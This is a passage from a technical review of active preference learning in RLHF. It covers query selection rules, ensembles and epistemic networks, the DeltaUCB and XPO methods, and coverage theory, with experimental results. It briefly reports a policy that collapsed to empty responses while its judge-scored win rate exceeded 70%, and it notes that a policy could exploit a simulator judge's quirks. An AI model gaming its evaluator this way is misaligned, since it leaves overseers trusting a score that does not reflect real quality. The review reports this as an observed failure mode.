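The methods described so far reduce uncertainty about every pair, even when the learner already knows which option is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that this wastes comparisons. If the first option's reward minus the second's is known to lie between 2 and 6, the first option is better, even though the interval is wide. For another pair, an interval from −0.5 to 1 is narrower but includes zero, so either option could still be better.

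Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair z for which

$$D(z)-|\hat\theta\cdot z|$$

is largest, where D(z) is the half-width of the confidence interval and the second term is the size of the predicted reward difference. For the two pairs above, the score is 2 − 4 = −2 and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the algorithm asks about the second. A negative score means that the order is settled.

For a more complicated algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a bound that depends on the actual problem instead of the worst case. The aim is to put every pair in a fixed pool in the right order. If λ gives the share of questions devoted to each pair and H(λ) is the average information in one answer, the leading term is

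$$\rho^{*}=\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z}\;\frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(\theta^{*}\cdot z)^2}$$

apart from logarithms. A pair increases the number of questions if it is hard to estimate and its two options are nearly tied. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method, which is smaller by at most a factor that depends on the largest reward difference in the pool. The factor is about 19 if that difference is 5 and about 2,750 if it is 10.

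The saving can be large. Suppose there are d separate questions, each testing one feature, and every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. Choosing questions only by the width of their intervals means cycling through all of them, which takes about d/ε² answers. The near-tie rule drops each question once it is clear which option is preferred, and needs about d + 1/ε² answers. With ten features and ε = 0.1, these are 1,000 and 110, up to a common factor.

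The saving applies to ordering every pair, though, and in this example misordering the last pair causes a loss of only 0.1. A developer who would accept that loss could stop early with either method. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model has to both find the best response and rank the mediocre ones. They do not establish how much a more accurate ranking improves the trained language model.

The full bound has large additional terms. For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features and a 5% risk of failure, the formula for the initial phase alone gives about five million answers. The tested version used 75 answers for this phase.

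Near-ties can also be uninformative, because the two options may be almost identical. Liu and colleagues give the information in one answer as p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the probability of preferring the first option and x is the difference between the two options' features. When the options are almost identical, x is small and the answer reveals little. If the reward has one feature with a weight of 1, the most informative pair differs by about 2.4 units, and the better option is preferred 92% of the time. A pair that differs by half a unit provides about an eighth as much information, and one that differs by 8 units about a twentieth. Large gaps can therefore be poor questions too, which is relevant to the experiments in the next section that favour large predicted gaps.

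The learner can also choose whom to ask. In models that Liu and colleagues describe, each annotator's reliability multiplies the reward difference before the logistic curve converts it to a probability. When two options are nearly tied, an annotator with twice the reliability of another provides four times the information. When the reward difference is 5, the more reliable annotator provides 97% less information than the other, because their answer is almost certain in advance.

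In Zhao and Jun's simulation, *uncertainty sampling*, which always picks the pair predicted to be closest to a tie, did much worse than random sampling. The pool had 100 artificial pairs, 40 of which were nearly tied and differed mainly along one shared direction. Uncertainty sampling kept picking these pairs and left the other directions almost untested.

They tested their own rule on stored human labels from a collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, training only the last layer of the reward model. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods, including APO and random sampling. The responses it picked out of eight also tended to score higher under two larger reward models, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

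### Comparisons arranged as chains or trees

A developer can also change which responses are available for comparison. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of generating them. In a *chain* dataset, the model writes each response independently. In a *tree* dataset, responses share their opening passages and then branch, so two may have the same first paragraph but different endings. Pairs are drawn at random in both cases, so neither involves active querying.

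Their theory treats responses as points in a network. A comparison links two responses directly, and similarities that the model learned in pretraining link others. The uncertainty about a reward difference depends on the path between the two responses. For diverse tasks, the uncertainty within a group of similar responses shrinks as M^(−α) when the responses are divided into M groups, where α is between 0 and 1. If the links from pretraining are unreliable, trees reduce the average uncertainty after n comparisons by a factor of

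$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n}$$

If those links are almost certain, chains are better by a factor of (log n)^(2α/(2+α)). In the other cases, trees and chains have the same growth rate. With 20,000 comparisons and α = 0.5, the advantage is about 1.4 for trees in the first case and 2.5 for chains in the second, ignoring constants. The theory therefore supports using trees only if the developer knows that the links are unreliable. It also assumes that people give a numerical score for how much better one response is than the other, which provides more information than only choosing the better one.

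Qiu and colleagues collected about 20,000 comparisons of each kind for each of three tasks and trained models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. Models trained with tree data beat those trained with chain data 74% of the time in conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in summarising dialogues, an average of 65%. The labeller could ignore the shared opening in tree data, so it had 21% less text to judge on average. These results favour trees but don't confirm the explanation, because two responses with the same opening differ in fewer ways and may simply be easier to judge.

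### What if the features or the uncertainty estimates are wrong?

These methods for choosing questions rely on features that capture what the owner cares about. Suppose she also dislikes noise, but no feature records it. Two routes that differ only in noise have a feature difference of zero, so the learner has zero uncertainty about how they compare and never asks about them. Random questions would expose the problem, because she would keep choosing the quieter route although the model predicts an even split.

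Zhao and Jun kept the language model's features fixed in their test, as their theory assumes. If developers train the whole reward model, the features change after every batch of answers, and the matrix V describes how well the questions covered the old features. Liu and colleagues note that design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

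The uncertainty estimates must also be about the right size. If the true errors are three times as large as the estimates, Ji and colleagues' algorithm may settle on a response that is worse by more than the gap and never ask about it again. ADPO could reinforce such mistakes because it trains on its own confident predictions. Choosing questions based on earlier answers can itself invalidate a confidence interval, so Zhao and Jun's theoretical algorithm asks the judge all the questions from its main phase a second time and fits the final reward only to the new answers. Bad estimates may also explain why asking about uncertain pairs sometimes did worse than asking random questions in Christiano and colleagues' tests.

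A simple safeguard is to draw half of the questions at random. The learner then needs at most about twice as many questions as with random sampling alone, however bad its uncertainty estimates are, because additional answers never remove information. In the carpet example, the learner can still split 1,000 questions evenly with this safeguard. The 500 random questions include about 495 on distance and 5 on the carpet, so the learner can choose about 5 more on distance and 495 more on the carpet.

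## How much has active querying saved in experiments?

The largest measured saving is about tenfold, in experiments where a program acted as the judge. Part of that saving came from updating the model continuously rather than from choosing the questions. In other experiments, random questions worked just as well as chosen ones. The saving depends on how well the learner can estimate its own uncertainty and how it uses the answers.

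### Estimating uncertainty in a large network

The matrix that measures uncertainty for a linear reward doesn't work for a large network, whose features change during training. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same answers. The models tend to agree where the answers determine the reward and disagree elsewhere.

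An ensemble of models can separate two kinds of uncertainty that look the same in a single model. If one model predicts that people will prefer response A to B half the time, the responses may be equally good, or the model may have too little data to predict which is better. If all ten models in an ensemble predict 50%, one more answer will hardly change their predictions. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but an answer will show which five are closer to the truth. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so a learner that picks the pair with the largest variance will ask about the second.

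Training many copies of a model with billions of parameters takes too much compute. An *epistemic neural network* produces similar disagreement with much less compute ("epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge). It takes an extra input, an index, and can give the same response a different reward for each index. In the versions for language models, one shared *backbone*, the body of a pretrained model, turns the prompt and response into features. Many small networks called *heads* each turn those features into a reward, and the index selects the head.

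The heads are useful only if they keep disagreeing about unfamiliar responses. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) penalises each head for moving away from its random starting weights. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) pairs each trainable head with a small random network that never changes, and adds the two outputs. Training can cancel out the random part where there is feedback to learn from, but elsewhere the random part remains and makes the heads differ.

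### A first tenfold saving

Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten heads on a frozen backbone from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the learner chose two of them for comparison. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the judge's choices according to the Bradley–Terry model. Two simulated judgments of the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time.

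The experiment compared four ways of choosing the two responses.

- *Passive* selection takes two random responses.
- *Boltzmann* selection favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- *Infomax* takes the pair on which the heads' predictions vary most.
- *Double Thompson sampling* picks a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then does the same with another random head. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best.

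Double Thompson sampling did best. With about a tenth as many comparisons, it matched what passive selection achieved with 30,000. Infomax did well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that earlier answers had shown to be poor. The ten heads predicted single answers no better than one head did, but they were much better at predicting several answers together, which suggests that their disagreement was meaningful.

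A tenfold saving in comparisons can correspond to a modest difference in quality. All four learners were levelling off by the end, and on a nearly flat curve even a small improvement takes many more comparisons. Each learner also trained only on its latest 3,200 answers, which may have limited what passive selection could achieve with 30,000 answers. The reward model only picked the best of 100 responses from a fixed language model.

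### Training a 9-billion-parameter model with 200,000 prompts

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained the language model as well. They started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had already had supervised training on example responses. They used each of 200,000 training prompts, on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, for one comparison. To simulate the human choices, they used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

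They compared four algorithms.

1. *Offline RLHF* collects all the comparisons from the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
2. *Periodic RLHF* repeats this after every 25,600 comparisons. Each time it fits a new reward model and policy to all the data so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
3. *Online RLHF* updates both models after every 64 comparisons. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them at random.
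4. *Information-directed exploration* updates the models in nearly the same way, but asks about the pair with the largest variance in predicted choice across 100 heads.

The last algorithm can choose from the 120 pairs that sixteen responses form. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods expressed a positive or negative sentiment, the pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the smallest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The judge's choice in the first pair shows which reading the judge considers correct, while the choice in the second can show only which wording the judge prefers. The additional heads increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

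Asghari and colleagues first had to solve a problem caused by frequent updates, which made earlier online methods suddenly get much worse after improving for a while. In these algorithms, the training signal for a response is its predicted probability of beating the other response, minus 1/2, so a likely loser gets a negative signal. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal, which didn't slow learning. They also tried training the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, but couldn't make this competitive.

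With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing the pairs?

This tenfold gain includes the benefit of continuous updates, because offline RLHF compares only responses from the starting model. Comparing with online RLHF, which uses random pairs, isolates the effect of choosing which pairs to ask about. Online RLHF also has a simpler reward head, but a larger one didn't improve it. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both continuous updates and choosing pairs, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. They plot these results but don't give a separate number for either change. According to them, active exploration reduced the feedback needed by a factor of two to five in earlier work.

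They also project that a million comparisons with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the following curve to the win rates of each algorithm, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants:

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

If b is the exponent for their algorithm and b′ the one for offline RLHF, the number of offline comparisons needed to match n of the algorithm's comparisons grows as n^(b/b′). In the two reported matches, 20,000 comparisons did as well as 200,000 offline ones, and a million did as well as a billion, which implies that b/b′ is about 2.2. Each doubling of n would then require about 4.5 times as many offline comparisons to match. The gain is very sensitive to this ratio, and if it were 1.9, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 340-fold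 instead of 1,000-fold.

The offline curve also has to be extrapolated to 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment used. The formula assumes that both algorithms eventually win every comparison with the starting model, but under a Bradley–Terry judge their win rates would approach 100% only if their rewards grew without limit.

No people gave labels in this experiment. The simulator supplied the training labels and was also used to evaluate the results, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have appeared to improve. Other researchers can't easily check the result either, because Asghari and colleagues deliberately describe only the main elements of their algorithms, which isn't enough to reproduce them.

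### Choosing pairs with a large gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that much less feedback was needed when the pairs chosen for comparison were ones in which one response was probably much better than the other. Thirty open-weight language models responded to each prompt, an epistemic neural network predicted the reward of every response, and a selection rule picked two. A large language model then scored both, and the one with the higher score was labelled as preferred.

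Two proposed rules are meant to find pairs of responses with a large gap in reward. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest difference between the highest plausible reward of one response and the lowest plausible reward of the other. *DRTS* draws two random sets of plausible rewards and pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other.

Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each dataset and separately fitted a reward model to the same data. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model's score is an average over four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

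| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model against a 0.6-billion one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

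With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random pairs, so one-sixth of the annotations was enough. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs in the table comes from the chat test. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

Double Thompson sampling performed best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments but did worse than random selection here. It often pairs two good responses, which helps a reward model find the best one. DPO trains the policy directly on the pair, and two similarly good responses give the policy little to imitate or avoid.

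### Why near-ties and large gaps can both be right

A comparison gives a reward model evidence, which is most valuable when the learner can't predict the answer. DPO instead trains on the pair to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. At the start of training, it gives every pair the same weight, regardless of the gap in reward.

Suppose that the responses in one pair differ in reward by 0.2 and those in another by 4. A Bradley–Terry judge picks the better response 55% of the time in the first pair and 98% in the second. If p is this probability, shifting a small amount of the policy's probability from the rejected response to the preferred one raises the expected reward in proportion to

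$$(2p-1)\times\text{gap}$$

which is 0.02 for the first pair and 3.9 for the second. The second pair is therefore about 190 times as useful as a training example, leaving aside what the policy learns about other responses. But if the learner already knows both gaps, the answer about the second pair is almost certain in advance and tells it next to nothing about the reward.

This also means that a smaller training set does not necessarily save the same share of human effort. If the learner can predict an answer with 98% confidence, it can use its own prediction as the label, as ADPO does. In an extreme case, the method in the last row of the table always treats the larger model's response as the preferred one, without asking any judge. It produced the best fine-tuned model, but a reward model trained on its data did poorly, and its advantage shrank with two alternatives to DPO. Random pairs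 also did well with those alternatives, but only in large numbers.

The difference between evidence and examples doesn't explain every result, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table. It may have done so because a moderately large gap can be more informative than a near-tie, as in the earlier single-feature example. DeltaUCB also favours responses with uncertain rewards, so not all the answers were predictable.

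### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Some prompts produce only responses of similar quality, so no pair has a large gap. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose leaving these prompts out. They generate several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the probability that one response in each pair is preferred to the other, and calculate the variance of these probabilities over all pairs. This *preference variance* measures how much one model's predictions differ between pairs, whereas the variance that Asghari and colleagues use measures how much many heads disagree about one pair.

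With five equally good responses, the preference variance is 0. If four are equally good and the fifth is far worse, four of the ten pairs have a clear winner and the variance is 0.1. If all ten pairs have a clear winner, the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. When the responses are about equally good, the labels are nearly random, and the updates from different pairs largely cancel out. The bound is only an upper limit, so high variance does not guarantee a useful update.

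The bound also uses the preferences implied by the policy itself, which are all 50–50 when DPO starts. So, taken literally, it would rule out any first step if the labeler had clear preferences. A second version uses an external reward model instead, but adds terms for the mismatch between that model and the policy. Guo and colleagues infer from their experiments that these terms are small enough to ignore.

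Those experiments compared training Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest variance. On a common automatic test that corrects for response length, the win rates were, in that order, 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8% for one collection of prompts, and 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9% for another. Choosing the highest-variance half instead of a random half thus raised the win rate by 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points.

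In another experiment, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset and 24.8% before training. This shows that most of the data was unnecessary, but Guo and colleagues didn't test a random 10%, so we don't know how much the selection helped. They describe the labels in this dataset, UltraFeedback, as human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset as synthetic, with a judge model scoring the responses. The method also needs a reward model before it can select anything, so a developer without one would first have to collect comparisons to train it.

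### Robots and judges who make mistakes

For control tasks, the *B-Pref* benchmark tests selection rules with several kinds of imperfect judge. Some choose according to the Bradley–Terry model or give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others can declare a tie, skip a pair in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

On a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, asking about pairs of clips with high uncertainty worked better than asking about random pairs. This held whether uncertainty was measured by disagreement within an ensemble or by how close a single model's prediction was to 50%. Choosing clips to cover as many different situations as possible worked no better than choosing at random and took longer to compute.

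When the judge could call a tie, the uncertainty-based rules also used more of their 2,000 questions on pairs that the judge considered equal, yet the robot still walked better. A tie does give some information to a learner that is uncertain which clip is better.

These results come from only one robot, and Christiano and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs sometimes did worse than random selection. Both learning algorithms in *B-Pref* often performed poorly when the judge gave wrong answers, even though they selected questions by ensemble disagreement. Ties and skipped pairs did much less harm, and on the four-legged robot they were more useful than perfect answers that always named a winner.

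### When random selection does as well

Active selection can fail because the uncertainty estimates are poor. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports a test that used an ensemble to choose questions from real human comparisons of summaries. One rule chose the comparison where the models' predictions had the largest variance, and another used a version of Thompson sampling. Neither gave a significant improvement. Poor uncertainty estimates probably explain the failure, because on artificial data where the noise in the answers was known exactly, they showed only a weak correlation even in the best case. Zhao and Jun found an improvement with stored human labels, using a different rule on fixed features, so a saving is possible with human labels.

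*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection while training language models with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new responses. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, each dataset had 10,000 examples, and reward models or GPT-5 models acted as judges. The active method first chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's probabilities.

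Random pairs usually did as well as actively chosen ones, or better. In the harmlessness tests, with a strong reward model as the judge, random selection was ahead by 4 percentage points for one policy and within 1 point of active selection for two others. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection was ahead by 7 points for one policy and 19 for another.

Active selection helped in some runs that would otherwise have collapsed. In one collapse, a policy learned to give only empty responses while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. With that policy and judge, average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 points under random selection and stayed about the same under active selection. These averages cover only three runs each and vary widely, since one collapse can account for most of the difference.

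Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need little steering, and that the current policy's responses are already informative enough for choosing among them at random to work. These responses all come from one model, so they probably have fewer large gaps between them than responses from the thirty models used by Melikidze and colleagues.

The selection rule may also be part of the problem. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a large margin, with the weight falling from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. A rule that selects the pairs with the largest margins can therefore choose ones that teach the policy little. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm avoids this because it selects pairs using disagreement in a separate reward model. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result doesn't show that disagreement-based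 selection would fail in the same setting.

Their method also took about 181 seconds per round of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. When a program provides the labels, taking twenty times as long is hard to justify. With human judges, three extra minutes of computing per round could be worthwhile if it saved enough answers, but in most of these tests random selection needed no more labels than active selection.

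## How does a pretrained model change the amount of feedback needed?

Pretraining can reduce the number of comparisons needed in three ways. A pretrained model supplies features that may make a complicated reward simple to express, it already produces some good responses for people to judge, and the trained policy can stay close to it. Experiments with reward models show the benefit of good features most directly. The evidence for the other two is mostly theoretical, and several of the theorems assume that the learner receives numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

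### Features learned from other people's judgements

The bounds for linear rewards assume the learner already knows the right features. Answers from other people can help find them. Suppose many owners have trained robots on the same floor, and their 400-entry reward tables are all mixtures of the same ten patterns, such as a dislike of carpets. A new owner's reward then has ten unknown weights instead of 400. If coverage is equally good, the bound for fixed data falls by a factor of 40.

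*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), an early paper on learning preferences from few answers, draws on meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Language models learn their first features by predicting text. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) added a second pretraining stage that used preferences inferred from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they paired two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs.

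Preferences learned in one subject carried over to others in a preliminary test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors with about 63% accuracy whether it was trained on preference pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone or from all StackExchange sites.

More forum data helped with some kinds of judgement but not with others.

- *Spotting flawed answers.* These tests pair a good answer with one that contains a factual error, misses the point or is incomplete. Prediction error fell steadily with more data at every model size.
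- *Spotting correct answers.* These tests cover subjects such as code and mathematics, where the answer can be checked. The largest model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
- *Matching people's tastes.* The labels came from Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4. More forum data didn't help at any model size, and the error sometimes rose.

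Wang, Lin and colleagues tested whether the forum stage reduces the number of new labels needed. They fine-tuned reward models on three existing datasets, with and without that stage. The table gives the average accuracy over eight tests with checkable answers.

| Comparisons in fine-tuning | 7B, no forum stage | 7B, forum stage | 72B, no forum stage | 72B, forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 67.3% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
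| 100,000 | 68.1% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| 800,000 | 72.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |

With 7,000 comparisons, the forum stage raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, making it more accurate than it was with 100,000 comparisons and no forum stage. With 800,000 comparisons, the gain was less than one point. The smaller model gained less from the forum stage with few comparisons, but its gain shrank more slowly as comparisons were added. On the tests of taste, the larger model gained about one point with 7,000 comparisons and about half a point with 800,000.

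These results suggest that the forum stage can replace tens of thousands of new labels, but the three datasets differ in more than size. Trained annotators labelled the smallest one, while a judge model scored the responses in the middle one, UltraFeedback. Using different amounts of the same dataset would give a cleaner estimate. Both versions also started from a language model that had already learned features from ordinary text, so the experiment measures only what the forum votes added. Those votes are also human feedback, though people gave them for another purpose.

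### A good response has to appear before anyone can prefer it

Training on preferences starts from a *base model*, which also affects which responses people see. If the base model gives a good response to some prompt with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 samples is good is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the probability is one in a million, that chance is only about 0.01%, and reaching 63% takes a million samples. Until the model produces a good response, people can only say which of two bad responses they prefer.

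The *coverage coefficient* measures how much more often the best policy π* gives a response than the base model does, for whichever prompt x and response y makes the ratio largest:

$$C=\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

A low C means good coverage. If the best policy always gives the good response, C is 100 in the first case and a million in the second. The coverage factor for fixed datasets, Λ, was less strict, because comparing two bad responses could improve it if the responses differed in the right features.

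A learner that only samples from its current policy can take a very long time to overcome poor coverage. Xie and colleagues prove this for online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and retrains on all the feedback so far. In their example, there are only two possible responses and the base model rarely gives the better one, so the learner almost never gets feedback showing that people prefer it. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.01, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the first 134,000 rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward.

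Their algorithm, XPO, makes the learner try such responses deliberately. In each round, the judge compares one response from the current policy with one from the base model. The next policy is the one that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i^-)}\right)$$

where y⁺ is the preferred response in each pair, y⁻ the rejected one and ỹ the one from the base model. The part with σ is the ordinary DPO loss, which fits the policy to the answers. The part with α lowers the probability of the base model's own responses, leaving more probability for those it rarely gives. If people dislike the new responses, the DPO loss makes them less likely again.

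The number of comparisons XPO needs doesn't depend on the coverage of the base model. Besides the exponential factor for the reward range, it grows as

$$\frac{C_{\min}\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where N is the number of candidate policies. C_min is the *coverability* of these policies, which is the lowest coverage coefficient that any single sampling distribution could achieve for all of them. With two possible responses, a distribution that gives each half the time achieves at most 2, even if the base model gives one of them once in a million.

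Coverability can still be very large. In the earlier example with one good response in a million, coverability is a million if each response has a candidate policy that always gives it. XPO can make up for a poor base model, but it can't avoid a long search in this case.

In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three rounds, with a preference model as the judge. XPO scored 29.4 and 27.2 on two chat tests, while the same procedure without the exploration term scored 27.3 and 24.9. They caution that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the experiment doesn't establish a benefit.

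### Fewer answers, more samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that poor coverage increases the computation needed but not necessarily the feedback. They count *reward queries*, in which the learner receives a numerical reward for a response, separately from samples drawn from the model. They note that their algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

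Their analysis covers policies that reweight the base model's responses according to d known features. XPO then needs on the order of d²/ε² reward queries, whatever the base model covers. But for any algorithm that asks about fewer than an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples in the worst case is at least on the order of

$$\min\{\,C,\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\,\}$$

if there are enough features. This is because knowing what a good response looks like is not the same as having one. In the example behind the bound, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The learner can draw about C samples from the base model until the response appears. Alternatively, it can guess weights for a policy that would favour this response, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of features.

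Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. It has two phases.

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and asks for their rewards only if the two differ in a direction that earlier questions have hardly tested.
2. It fits a reward to the answers and uses it to filter further samples from the base model, keeping those with a high fitted reward more often. It asks about some of the responses it keeps and refits the reward. Where the first phase left the reward too uncertain, the filter ignores the fitted value.

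The elliptical-potential argument from the section on active querying explains why the first phase needs little feedback. With ten features and an uncertainty threshold of u = 0.5, at most about 165 pairs can exceed the threshold, whether the algorithm draws a thousand pairs or a million. The total number of reward queries doesn't depend on C, but the number of samples grows in proportion to it. The trained policy also has to filter about C samples from the base model each time it answers a prompt. If C is a million, learning may need little feedback, but each answer requires about a million samples.

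Foster and colleagues also show that changing the training objective can't always solve this problem. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no algorithm that explores only with the reweighted policies can guarantee both modest feedback and a modest running time. XPO is one of these algorithms, so it may need an impractical amount of computation to achieve its low query complexity.

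A learner can need far fewer samples if it explores token by token. Suppose a good response has 20 tokens and the base model gives each correct next token with probability 1/2. The base model then gives the whole response with probability of about one in a million, so C is about a million if the best policy always gives that response. But at each step, the correct token is only twice as likely under the best policy as under the base model. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on this per-token ratio. The algorithm requires that token-by-token choices based on the known features can represent the best policy, and a reward that is linear in those features doesn't guarantee this.

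### Coverage over many prompts

A single coefficient describes only the worst case, and a base model can do well on most prompts and badly on a few. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore use a *coverage profile*. For each N, it gives the probability that a response drawn from a desired policy π is at least N times as likely under π as under the pretrained model:

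$$\text{Cov}_N=P_{\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Suppose each prompt has one correct response, which the pretrained model gives with probability 0.01 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. The worst-case coefficient is a million, but Cov_1000 is only 10%. Drawing 1,000 responses almost always produces the correct one when its probability is 0.01, so best-of-n can succeed on about 90% of prompts. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that this relationship between Cov_N and best-of-n's success rate holds in general, up to constants, for tasks with rewards of 0 or 1.

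The usual measure of pretraining, how well a model predicts the next token, is a poor guide to this profile. In the example, the KL divergence between the desired policy and the pretrained model is about 5.5. The general inequality that connects the two,

$$\text{Cov}_N\le\frac{\text{KL}}{\log N-1}$$

then guarantees only that Cov_1000 is at most 94%, when it is really 10%. For long responses the guarantee gets worse, because the divergence tends to grow with length. The paper's main theorem shows that training a model to predict text can improve coverage faster than it reduces this divergence, without the penalty for length. In an experiment with a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was also the better predictor of whether one of N responses would be correct.

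The theorem does not directly give the number of comparisons people must make. If a program or an already trained reward model scores the responses, drawing 1,000 of them takes no human work. But finding the best one through human comparisons takes 999 comparisons per prompt, even with a judge who never makes a mistake.

### When every sample needs an answer

Poor coverage does increase the amount of feedback if the learner has to ask about every response it samples. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse this case for tasks in which each prompt has exactly one correct response. The feedback is again a reward query, which returns 1 for the correct response and 0 for any other. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, their method raises that probability to 1 − ε with about

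$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, where γ is the margin by which the features separate the correct next token from the others. For ε = 0.05, the term in brackets is 120 if α is 0.01 and about a million if α is one in a million. They prove that this rate is close to the best possible.

When the base model does no better than guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response, so in the worst case the number of reward queries grows exponentially with length. The paper's experiment shows the same barrier. On prompts where the base model had almost no chance of success, training with rewards for complete responses left the average probability of a correct response at about zero, though it helped on other prompts.

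The apparent contradiction with the result of Foster and colleagues comes from different assumptions about what feedback on one response reveals about the others. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, feedback on even a low-reward response provides information about the weights, and so about every other response. In the earlier example with a million responses, the reward is 1 for a perfect response and 0 for all others, so comparing two wrong responses doesn't help.

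Feedback on partial answers can remove the barrier. With a *process reward*, the learner finds out after each token whether the response is correct so far. If a response has 20 tokens and there are two choices for each, guessing the whole response can take about a million attempts, whereas checking each choice in turn takes at most 40. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with a process reward, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the response. A person who says which of two failed attempts got further gives similar information, although the theorem doesn't cover such comparisons.

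### The base model as an anchor

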